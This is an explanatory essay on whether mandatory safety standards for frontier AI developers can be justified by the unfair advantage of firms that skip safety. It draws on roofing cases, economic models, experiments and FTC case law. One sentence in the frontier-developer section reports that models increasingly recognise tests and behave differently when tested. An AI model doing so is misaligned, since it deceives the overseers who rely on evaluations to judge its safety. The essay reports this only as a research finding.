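# Justifying mandatory AI safety standards by the unfair advantage of firms that skip safety

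## The argument and the terms it uses

Most industrial countries require firms to take safety precautions, such as putting guards on machines or scaffolds on building sites. The usual defence of these laws is that they prevent injuries. Another, at least a century old, is that they prevent unfair competition. A firm that skips a precaution has lower costs and can use the saving to win customers from a firm that takes it. A law that binds both firms removes this advantage. Since about 2023 governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and people have applied the same reasoning to them: a company that spends months testing a new system may fall behind one that releases immediately. Whether this justifies a legal minimum for AI companies depends on exactly what people who use the argument are claiming, and they often make several claims at once.

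Two builders bidding to repair the same roof illustrate the argument. One includes a scaffold in her price, and the other plans to work without one. The building's owner knows little about how either will do the job and picks the lower price. The careful builder must then either lose work of this kind or leave out the scaffold herself, and if she leaves it out, the next careful builder faces the same choice. Working without a scaffold also puts people in the street at risk from falling tiles, though they had no say in the deal and get none of the saving. If the law requires a scaffold on every such job, and inspectors enforce it, each builder can pay for one without losing customers to a builder who doesn't. On this argument, the state may therefore impose the precaution on everyone.

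Something close to this happened in Bracknell, in southern England, in August 2014. Construction Enquirer's *Reckless roofer snubs scaffold to undercut rivals* (2016) reported that Terry Colwell took on a roof repair for £650 and worked up to eight metres above the ground, with no scaffold and nothing to protect the public from falling objects. A scaffold would have cost between £1,400 and £1,500, so a competitor who used one would have had to charge more than twice Colwell's price just to cover it. Bracknell News put the gap between his bid and those of other companies at around £1,000. Magistrates fined him £2,000 and ordered him to pay £1,966 in costs. The inspector from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, complained that he had undercut another roofing company.

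Colwell pleaded guilty to a safety breach, so the legal duty already existed when he ignored it. A rule removes the advantage only if firms expect to pay more for breaking it than they save. In *Fines against a host of construction companies* (2025), the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries described one roofing business that it had inspected nine times in three years, with more than a dozen findings of wilful violation. An official there said the motive was often "to save time and make more money", and the department added that homeowners often look only at the price. These are a regulator's impressions rather than measurements, but they match the argument's two assumptions, that firms save money by skipping safety and that customers cannot see what was skipped.

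### Four terms

A *minimum safety standard* is a legal duty for every covered firm to take stated safety measures, whatever its rivals do. For example, a roofer who is required to use scaffolds is not excused because every other roofer in town works without them. "Minimum" means that firms and governments may go further. *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) set general duties for employers and left each member state of the European Communities free to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

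*Undercutting* means winning trade by offering a lower price or an earlier release made possible by leaving out safety measures that rivals take. A roofer who invents a cheaper scaffold that holds just as well is competing on cost without undercutting anyone in this sense. A roofer who leaves out the scaffold, charges the normal price and keeps the savings puts passers-by in the same danger, but isn't undercutting either, because the omission takes no trade from rivals.

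*Third-party harm* is injury or risk that falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers. The pedestrian below the roof is a clear example. Workers are harder to classify because, unlike the pedestrian, they have a contract with the firm and can, at least in principle, refuse a dangerous job or ask for more money to do it. This difference matters to the history of the undercutting argument because the legislators who developed it mostly had workers in mind.

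A *compliant firm* takes the safety measures in question, whether or not the law yet requires them. For example, a builder who included the cost of a scaffold in her price before any statute required one counts as compliant.

### Three claims that people run together

Senator Harrison Williams made the whole argument in a short speech during the Senate debate on the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the first general US federal law on workplace safety, which he sponsored. Stender, then the assistant secretary of labor in charge of enforcement, quotes the speech at length in *Enforcing the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*. Williams said that less concerned employers too often undercut the conscientious ones. He added that many employers, smaller ones above all, could not invest in safety and survive "unless all are compelled to do so". He also argued that some states'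 shortsightedness undermined the efforts of more vigorous states. Williams presented these three points as a single case for the bill, but they are separate claims, and each can be true where the others are false.

The *fairness claim* is that undercutting wrongs the compliant firm, which loses trade whether or not anyone gets hurt. The other roofing company in Bracknell lost the job even though no tile struck a passer-by. The claim's weak point is that firms lose trade to cheaper rivals all the time and the law normally does nothing about it, so anyone who makes the claim has to explain why this way of being cheaper is wrongful.

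The *downward-pressure claim* is a prediction that firms which would otherwise take a precaution will drop it once rivals gain by leaving it out, until safety falls across the industry. Standards justified this way are meant to protect the public, including workers. Williams thought the pressure was worst where a hazard causes illness only years after exposure. He said an employer in that position seldom pays for his own neglect, and so does not even save on workmen's compensation by being careful. A separate model is needed to explain how lost trade leads to lower standards, and when it does not. The Bracknell case cannot settle this, because neither newspaper reported that the undercut roofing company gave up scaffolds afterwards.

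The claim that skipping safety endangers the public does not depend on the claim that it is unfair to compliant firms. If every roofer in a town reluctantly stopped using scaffolds, no compliant firm would be left to treat unfairly, but the danger to people in the street would be at its highest.

The *lax-jurisdiction claim* is about protecting governments' power to regulate, rather than protecting firms. A state may relax strict rules, or never pass them, if it would lose factories or sales to a state with looser ones. Stender's example is betanaphthylamine, a chemical that doctors had linked with bladder cancer. Pennsylvania banned its manufacture, use and storage, and the manufacturer moved the plant to Georgia, which did not regulate it. This example shows a firm moving to escape a ban, but it doesn't show Pennsylvania relaxing its rules in response, which is the effect the claim describes.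 MacLaury (1981) reports that effect in general terms in *The job safety law of 1970*, writing that states with strong safety laws tended to lose industry to states with weaker ones, and that this limited what they were willing to enact.

Governments have made the same point about one another. According to the preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, the 1919 treaty that set up the international body for labour standards, a nation that fails to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. The Council of the European Communities gave a similar reason for its 1989 directive, saying that national safety rules differed so widely that they might allow competition at the expense of health and safety. These passages are good evidence of why governments acted but much weaker evidence that standards had been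 falling, since the drafters of a treaty or statute have a strong reason to describe the problem as serious. Such a decline is popularly called a *race to the bottom*, in which firms or governments repeatedly cut standards to avoid losing business to one another. Scholars of labour law still disagree about how often it happens.

The claims also call for different remedies. If the fairness claim were the whole complaint, the careless roofer could compensate the careful one for the lost job and keep working above the pavement without a scaffold. Compensation would not be enough, because the pedestrian below would still be at risk. The downward-pressure claim calls for a rule that binds every firm selling in the same market. The lax-jurisdiction claim calls for a rule from a higher level of government, an agreement between states, or conditions on goods from outside, because the strict state's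 own law is under strain.

### What it means for a court to accept a justification

A legislature can pass a safety standard for any reason, but in many legal systems a firm may then challenge the law, and the government has to be able to justify it. A court that accepts the justification has found only that the government was entitled to act on it, not that the law is wise or that the economic argument behind it is correct.

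Courts first look for a legitimate aim. Protecting pedestrians from falling tiles is legitimate, but protecting the income of established roofers, with no benefit to anyone else, is a doubtful aim. They then look for a link between the rule and the aim. Requiring scaffolding on any job above a certain height is plainly related to the danger of falling tiles. Requiring every roofer to have ten years in the trade is less related to it, and a judge might suspect that the real purpose is to keep newcomers out.

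The last element is evidence, and the amount required varies widely. Under the most lenient standard, the challenger must show that no reasonable legislator could have thought the rule would help, which is nearly impossible. Under the strictest, the government must prove that the problem exists, that the rule reduces it, and sometimes that no milder rule would have worked as well. Which standard applies depends on who made the law and whom it burdens. Courts tend to examine a rule more closely when it burdens outside sellers than when it treats everyone in a trade alike.

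So it matters which claim a government relies on. If it pleads fairness to compliant firms, its stated aim is to protect some sellers from others, which is the aim courts suspect most readily. Public safety is a much easier aim to defend. The danger of falling tiles may be reason enough for a scaffold rule, but it does not explain why the rule must bind firms that already behave well or would like to, or why a national government should legislate where towns and states already have rules. The undercutting argument is meant to explain both, but it depends on a prediction about how firms or other governments will behave, and a strict court will require the government to prove that prediction.

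### Frontier developers and the measures that cost them time and money

*General-purpose AI* refers to models and systems that can do many different kinds of task, from writing text and computer code to producing images. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable of these models. No natural cutoff separates frontier models from the rest, so each law sets its own threshold, usually by the amount of computation used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares such rules up to June 2026. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations whose developer has revenue of at least $500 million a year. The European Union's heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites estimates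 that in May 2026 three models were above the higher threshold and around fifteen were between the two. A competitor just below a threshold has none of the duties that start there, and it may be selling to the same customers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes most of the safety measures at issue. Before release, a developer can run evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Both mainly delay the release. Security means protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft, and it requires staff and equipment. Monitoring after release means watching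 how people use the model and shutting out those who abuse it. A developer that also vets users beforehand will turn away some paying customers. An outside audit requires the company to give independent experts access and wait for their findings. The company can also release a model to a small group first, which postpones most of the income.

Many developers set out these measures in a *safety framework*, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. The safeguard can cost far more than a round of tests. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta committed not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and OpenAI committed to halt further development at its "critical" level until safeguards were good enough. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that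 keeps such a promise leaves a large investment idle while its competitors keep selling.

Bengio and colleagues draw the same connection as the builders' example. They write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious ones. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties. When somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, the victim is neither the developer nor its customer. Bengio and colleagues add that a company has less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which is close to what Williams told the Senate about slow industrial diseases. Their claim that firms "may" face disadvantages describes a plausible incentive, but isn't evidence of what developers have actually done.

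In one respect, the comparison with scaffolding makes the AI case look stronger than it is, because nobody doubts that scaffolds help. For AI, Bengio and colleagues report only limited evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world. They also note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to behave differently when tested. A government that makes such tests compulsory will find it harder to show that its rule serves its aim than a government that requires scaffolds.

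The EU, California and New York have already made some of these measures binding on frontier developers. Nearly everything CSIS compared included the same core measures: assessing risks, taking steps to reduce them, and adopting and publishing a safety framework. The rules differ on outside audits. Illinois's S.B. 315 makes them compulsory, while California only requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

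Much of the rest is voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS counts twenty signatories. By June 2026, the US federal government had agreements with five companies to examine models before release, but no company has to join. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is also optional, though a developer that declines must still meet the duties in the EU's AI Act that the code spells out. A purely voluntary promise doesn't solve the careful builder's problem, because a company that keeps it pays for safety work and a rival that never signed does not. Companies that sign may also fail to follow through. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite checked how far AI companies had kept an earlier set of voluntary commitments and found the record uneven.

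## How competition can push safety below what every firm would prefer

The claim that competition pushes safety below what every firm would prefer depends on five premises: safety adds to a firm's costs, buyers cannot see it or do not pay for it, firms that skip it win business, rivals who lose business then skip it too, and much of the harm falls on people other than the firms and their buyers. Any of these premises can be false in a particular industry, and the case for a legal minimum depends on which one is false.

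Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed the economics of competition and accidents and found that competition can depress safety spending when most of it is fixed and comes before any sales. Testing an AI model before release is this kind of spending, because the company pays for the tests once, however many customers the model later attracts. With more competitors, each firm has fewer sales to spread the cost over. A £10 million test programme comes to £10 per customer for a firm with a million customers and £50 for a firm with 200,000. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues for compulsory insurance in the article, but this part of it summarises other economists' models.

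The premise about buyers covers both those who can't see a precaution and those who can see it but won't pay for it. The owner of the roof in the builders' example knows little about how either builder will work. Car buyers in 1956 could see that Ford was offering seat belts for an extra $9, but *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) recounts that the campaign failed to give Ford a competitive edge. Telling buyers about a precaution they can't see may be enough, but a label changes little if they can already see it and still won't pay. Seat belts also protect the person who buys them, whereas someone hiring a roofer has much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers in the street.

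The claim that losing customers leads firms to lower their safety standards needs the most argument. A careful firm that loses customers could instead advertise its safety record or accept a smaller market share. It will copy its careless rival only if doing so is more profitable than staying careful.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms earn 100 each and safety measures cost a firm 10. If only one firm skips them, it takes 20 of revenue from the other. Each unsafe firm damages public trust in the industry, which costs each firm 8. It also causes 30 of harm to outsiders.

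| | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | Harm to outsiders | Earnings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the measures | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Only A skips them | 112 | 62 | 30 | 144 |
| Both skip them | 84 | 84 | 60 | 108 |

If B is careful, A earns 112 by skipping and 90 by being careful. If B skips, A earns 84 by skipping and 62 by being careful. A therefore gains 22 by skipping whatever B does, because it saves 10 and gains 20 in trade but loses 8 in trust. B is in the same position, so both skip, and each earns 84 instead of the 90 it would earn if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would vote for a law requiring both to be careful, even if neither cared about outsiders. A firm can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while skipping the measures it wants the law to require.

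The law works only if the expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than 22. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be above 88. A regulator who considered only the 10 that the measures cost would set the fine far too low, because the penalty also has to outweigh the value of the trade a firm wins by skipping them. In the Bracknell case, even ignoring the value of winning the job, the £1,400 scaffold would have seemed cheaper to the roofer only if he expected a more than 35% chance of paying the £3,966 in fine and costs.

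Even without the 20 of trade at stake, each firm would gain 2 by skipping safety, because skipping saves 10 and costs the firm itself only 8 in trust. Competition would change the outcome if each unsafe firm cost both firms 12 instead. Neither would then skip just to save 10, but with the 20 of trade at stake, skipping would gain 18 and both would do it. The pressure that one firm's omission puts on its rivals through lost trade is a *competition externality*.

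Now suppose that there is no shared loss of trust. A firm that skips safety alone earns 120 and leaves its rival with 70. If both skip it, each earns 100, compared with 90 if both are careful. Both firms now prefer a market with no safety measures, and a law requiring those measures makes them both poorer. The only remaining argument for the law is that each firm can prevent 30 of harm to outsiders by spending 10. That is a good argument, but it is the ordinary case for safety regulation and would apply equally if the firms did not compete.

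With these figures, the firms gain from a common rule only if each unsafe firm costs each of them more than 5. The claim that a standard is in the industry's own interest is therefore a factual claim about how much one firm's accident hurts the others. Trout expects this effect to be considerable for frontier AI, and compares it with the damage that the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power. The comparison is untested because no AI accident on that scale has happened.

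### Why economists do not count the lost trade

When only A skips safety, the two firms together earn 174, which is their original 200 minus the 10 that B spends on safety and the 16 that they lose in trust. The 20 of trade that A gains does not change the total, because B loses the same amount. Economists call this a transfer. It matters a great deal to B, but by itself it makes society neither richer nor poorer.

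A loss that reaches others only through prices or market share is a *pecuniary externality*. A roofer who invents a cheaper scaffold imposes such a loss on every competitor, and so does anyone who opens a town's second bakery. If the law treated these losses as injuries, it would prevent most of the improvements that competition brings. So B's loss of 20 can't by itself justify a rule against A.

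This reasoning assumes that buyers know what they are getting and that people can buy and sell protection against every risk that concerns them. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that when these conditions fail, the gains and losses from price changes generally no longer cancel out, so some tax or subsidy could in principle make everyone better off. Roofing meets neither condition. An owner who cannot see how a builder works may choose a careless one without preferring a careless job. A pedestrian has no practical way to pay the builder to put up a scaffold or to charge him for the risk of walking underneath. The result is very general, however, and does not show which intervention would help or whether a safety standard is the right one.

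Lost trade can also matter because of what it causes. If losing 20 leads B to drop its own precautions, B then does 30 of harm to outsiders. A legislator measuring the harm from undercutting should count the 30 but not the 20.

One alternative to a safety standard is to make firms pay for the harm they do. If each unsafe firm had to compensate outsiders for the full 30, it would lose 8 by skipping safety instead of gaining 22, and neither firm would need a standard to make it careful. Trout reports that in the simplest models of accidents to third parties, competition does not push care below the efficient level once firms are liable for the damage.

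Liability works less well when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose the 30 is an average that comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing 30,000. A firm with assets of 5,000 cannot pay more than that, so its expected bill is 5 and skipping safety still gains it 17. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental damage. However, in a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout describes, firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident may take more care than is efficient, while firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits take too little.

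### Models in which safety ends up too low

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) modelled a market in which buyers know the average quality but not the quality of any particular seller, so they pay every seller the same price. Better sellers have better opportunities elsewhere, so some leave. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price and causes more of the good sellers to leave.

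Suppose half of a town's roofers are careful. Customers value a careful job at £1,800 and a careless one at £600, so if they can't tell which they will get, they pay at most the average, £1,200. Careful roofers leave because they can earn £1,500 doing other work, while careless ones stay because they could earn only £500 elsewhere. A minimum standard that excludes careless work brings the careful roofers back, and each of their jobs is worth £300 more than they could earn elsewhere. The town loses careless jobs that were each worth £100 more than those roofers could earn elsewhere, but it gains overall. If careful roofers could earn £1,750 elsewhere, the same standard would gain £50 for each careful job and lose £100 for each careless one, leaving the town worse off.

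Leland likewise found that a standard helps in some markets and hurts in others. It is more likely to help where buyers care strongly about quality, extra quality costs little to provide, and demand does not fall much as the price rises. He also warned that a profession allowed to write its own standard will probably set it too high, which bears on the later discussion of entrants shut out by standards. In his model, poor quality harms the buyers themselves, so the case for a standard does not depend on risk to outsiders.

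*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will avoid disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. A disaster is equally bad for every team. The model also includes enmity, which is how much teams mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

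Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and that enmity is at its highest. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win with anything just under 0.5, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If a law required every team to reach at least 0.5, the leader could raise its level to 0.8 and still win, because the follower could no longer overtake it by going below 0.5. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 20%.

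Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about one another's abilities, which counts against the idea that openness between competitors will make a race safer. But the model is bleak partly because it assumes that the winner takes everything, no customer pays more for a safer system, and safety always slows development.

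### Models in which competition helps or a weak standard hurts

Under different assumptions, competition can raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several firms competing for customers, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or faces regulatory penalties. Spending on safety reduces these costs, so it can help an agency take business from the others, whereas in the payoff example it loses business.

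Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For two firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each firm's incentive to reduce accident costs is a third stronger than it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit. The incentive is stronger because part of what a firm gains from a safer product comes out of its rivals' sales, which economists call business-stealing. Trout describes the same effect in older work on dangerous products, where firms selling close substitutes sometimes spend too much on safety and firms selling more distinctive products spend too little.

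In Tsoy's model, however, each firm invests less in safety as the number of firms grows, because each sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale. The company that supplies the AI model may also invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and does not capture the full benefit of its safety work. A frontier developer is much more like this supplier than like the travel agencies. Tsoy's main analysis has only one supplier, so it contains no race between developers, and Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of it.

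Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) raise a different challenge in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showing that a legal minimum can make a product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can make it safer, and customers pay more for a safer product. The two firms agree beforehand how to split the revenue.

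In their simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no law, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the law then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must add the whole 0.49 or give up the product, and it still makes a tiny profit by going ahead. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245. Without the law, the developer would lose profit by investing nothing, because the specialist would add only 0.25 and both firms would have a worse product to sell.

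The fall is small here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard of this kind backfires whenever the two firms share revenue and costs take this form. The effect is larger when the developer keeps more of the revenue. They also find that binding both firms at a suitable level can help everybody. If the developer must add at least 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The law lets each firm rely on the other's effort, much as in the payoff example. These results bear on whom a legislator should bind and how strictly, rather than on whether to regulate at all.

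Tsoy finds no such backfiring. A minimum safety standard for the firms that use the AI model never reduces the combined investment of those firms and the supplier, although a very strict one can make the technology unprofitable. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing also differs, because Laufer's firms agree on their shares before anyone invests, while Tsoy's supplier invests first and then negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a safer model.

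These models differ from the undercutting argument mainly in who bears the losses from poor safety. In Tsoy's model the firms bear them when something goes wrong, and in Laufer's a safer product brings in more revenue. Neither model includes an outsider like the pedestrian. Both are therefore more convincing for a chatbot that misinforms a paying customer than for an AI system that helps somebody attack a stranger's computer. In the second case the developer's customers may not care, and the victim, who isn't a customer, can't take business elsewhere.

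### Evidence from a staged race and from car inspections

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money. They put participants in pairs and told them that each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. When one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player got 2.4.

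The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better if both chose safe, as in the original payoff example. In the 10% group, they would do slightly better if both chose unsafe, as in the version with no shared loss.

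The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

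Their best-known findings come from unplanned analyses. In a model without interactions between the predictors, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This seems to fit the fourth premise, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. The researchers' pre-registered method allows for such differences between pairs. With that method, the estimate for the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and fell just short of statistical significance.

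The result in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe after a round in which both had played safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition, and unsafe play could not hurt anyone outside the race. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to an opponent than about whether competition makes companies endanger the public.

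Vehicle inspections fit the undercutting argument more closely, because people other than the garage and its customer breathe the exhaust. In many places private garages carry out the official emissions test, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of the cars they tested, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The paper argues that such leniency is especially likely where garages have little freedom to compete on price.

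This evidence covers a large amount of real commercial behaviour and fits the premises about trade and outsiders well. It also shows that the mechanism can work even when customers aren't ignorant, since drivers want a pass and may go elsewhere if they don't get one. However, the study found an association, and garages in crowded markets may differ from isolated ones in other ways. It also doesn't show that garages were once strict and became lenient in response to one another.

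The law already required the garages to test honestly, so the study is also a warning about enforcement. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. A stricter standard may achieve little if inspectors depend on the firms or customers they are checking. Compulsory AI audits could have the same problem if developers choose and pay their auditors.

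Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study whose models linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The study measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead.

Evidence on pollution more generally is less consistent. Trout cites one study in which firms in industries dominated by a few companies invested more in controlling pollution, and later work that contradicted it. Studies of financial pressure are somewhat clearer. They find that firms with low operating margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Strong competition can cause low margins, but so can bad management or a fall in demand, and a safety standard that raises costs may lower margins further.

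## When a rival's advantage is unfair and when a rule against it is mere protection

A careful builder can lose a job to a roofer who invents a cheaper scaffold or to one who works without a scaffold. She loses the same amount either way, and economists would call both losses transfers. If only the second roofer's advantage is unfair, the difference must lie in how the two roofers cut their costs.

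Once scaffolds are compulsory, a careful builder can complain that the second roofer broke the law, as Terry Colwell did in Bracknell. A legislature still deciding whether to make them compulsory can't use that reason, because until the law passes, a roofer without a scaffold isn't breaking it. The legislature needs an account of unfairness that applies before there is a rule. American judges worked one out in the 1920s and 1930s, in cases about underwear and children's sweets.

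### Penny candy with a gamble in it

R. F. Keppel & Bro. was one of many American manufacturers that sold candy to shops in boxes, from which children bought single pieces for a cent or so. Besides ordinary boxes, which the trade called "straight goods", Keppel made "break and take" boxes, which added a gamble. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934) describes three of them. One held 120 pieces at a cent each, four of which had a cent hidden in the wrapper and so were free. Another held 60 pieces, ten priced at one cent, ten at two and forty at three, and the child learned the price only after unwrapping one. The third held 200 pieces, a few with coloured centres that won more candy or a set of pencils.

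Each box came with a display card that appealed to children, and shops near schools sold much of the candy. The pieces were smaller or of worse quality than candy sold at a comparable price without the gamble. The gamble cost little to provide, because the pennies hidden in the first box totaled four cents on sales of $1.20. Keppel sold about $234,000 worth of these boxes a year, and at least forty manufacturers used the same method.

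The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law whose Section 5 bans "unfair methods of competition". In a case about "break and take" boxes, which sold candy to children with a chance of a prize, the FTC found that children preferred the gamble and that makers of ordinary candy had lost a substantial amount of trade. Many manufacturers refused to sell the boxes because they thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble, and this put them at a disadvantage. Others disliked the practice but adopted it to avoid losing trade. The case is a small example of the downward pressure that firms skipping safety are said to put on their rivals.

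The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, but a federal appeals court set the order aside. In the court's view, the boxes didn't create a monopoly, deceive anyone, or injure Keppel's competitors, since those competitors were free to sell the same thing. That last argument would defeat almost any complaint about undercutting, because competitors are usually free to cut the same corner, as builders are when a rival leaves out the scaffold.

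The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It accepted that there was no fraud and that competitors could protect their sales by copying Keppel, but it saw that option as the source of the unfairness, because each competitor had to either lose business or take up a practice that it was "under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

If the reasoning had stopped there, any firm with an unusual conscience could have asked the government to restrain its rivals. A baker who believes it is wrong to trade on Sundays, for example, also has to give up her principles or lose customers. The Court therefore looked for reasons that did not depend on the objectors' own opinions. The boxes exploited children, who were too young to judge what they were buying. People throughout the community had also condemned gambling devices of this sort, and the common law and criminal statutes had long treated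 them as contrary to public policy. The Court did not think it needed to decide whether any state's gambling laws covered the boxes.

The Court also said that the 1914 law does not authorise regulation with "no purpose other than that of relieving merchants from troublesome competition", or regulation that merely censors the morals of business people. Nor may the FTC ban every unethical practice regardless of its consequences. So the losses of the manufacturers who refused to sell the boxes were part of the case against Keppel, but would not have been enough without the harm to children.

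The FTC's evidence also mattered. Courts have the last word on what is unfair, but the justices said they would hesitate to reject a conclusion based on "clear, specific and comprehensive findings supported by evidence". The FTC had established how the boxes worked, who bought them, where the trade went and how competitors responded. When Senator Williams said in 1970 that careful employers were "too often undercut", he made a similar accusation against whole industries without comparable evidence.

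### False wool and cheap pine

The reasoning about competitors came from an earlier case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922) concerned underwear sold in boxes labelled "Natural Wool" or "Australian Wool", although some of it was only ten per cent wool. The appeals court had remarked that conscientious manufacturers might prefer not to use such labels, but thought it was not the FTC's business to stop others from using them. The Supreme Court disagreed because false labels took customers from manufacturers who told the truth. It held that this was unfair even if the honest manufacturers could have protected their trade by lying as well, and even though mislabelling had become so common that most dealers no longer believed the labels.

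The order against Winsted let the company keep making mixed-fibre garments and selling them at any price. It could even keep the word "wool" on the box if it added "cotton". Winsted lost only the trade it had won by misleading buyers, and it could still compete by using cheaper material. A safety rule can likewise remove the savings a firm makes by endangering people and leave all its other savings alone.

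Timber dealers were in a position closer to the builders'. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co*, which the Supreme Court decided a few weeks before Keppel's case, retailers often filled orders for white pine with a different wood, sold as California white pine. Some didn't know the difference, while others knowingly delivered the inferior wood because it cost them less. Well-informed, honest dealers supplied real white pine and were at a disadvantage. As with the scaffold, the seller saves money by leaving out something the buyer can't easily check.

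Keppel's case is the more useful precedent for safety because it involved no deception, and a roofer who never promised a scaffold has deceived nobody either. But Keppel's victims were customers, whereas the person under the roof is a passer-by. Like the children who bought Keppel's candy, the passer-by cannot protect herself from the transaction, but this is an analogy, and the Court did not rule on harm to outsiders. The candy makers also knew exactly what they objected to, and much of the industry shared the objection. In a young industry, careful firms may disagree about which precautions a decent competitor would take, which would make it harder for a court to find that omitting one was unfair.

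### How the FTC reads the same words in 2026

Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition is still in force, but FTC commissioners have never settled how much it covers. Mondaq's *Old Debates Die Hard* traces the recent changes. In 2015 the FTC issued a statement tying the ban closely to the ordinary antitrust laws, which deal mainly with monopoly and with agreements between competitors. It withdrew that statement in 2021 and issued a much broader one in 2022. Under the 2022 statement, conduct can be unfair if it is, for example, coercive, exploitative or deceptive and tends to harm competitive conditions, even without proof that the firm has market power. When it announced the change, the FTC contrasted such tactics with "competing on the merits".

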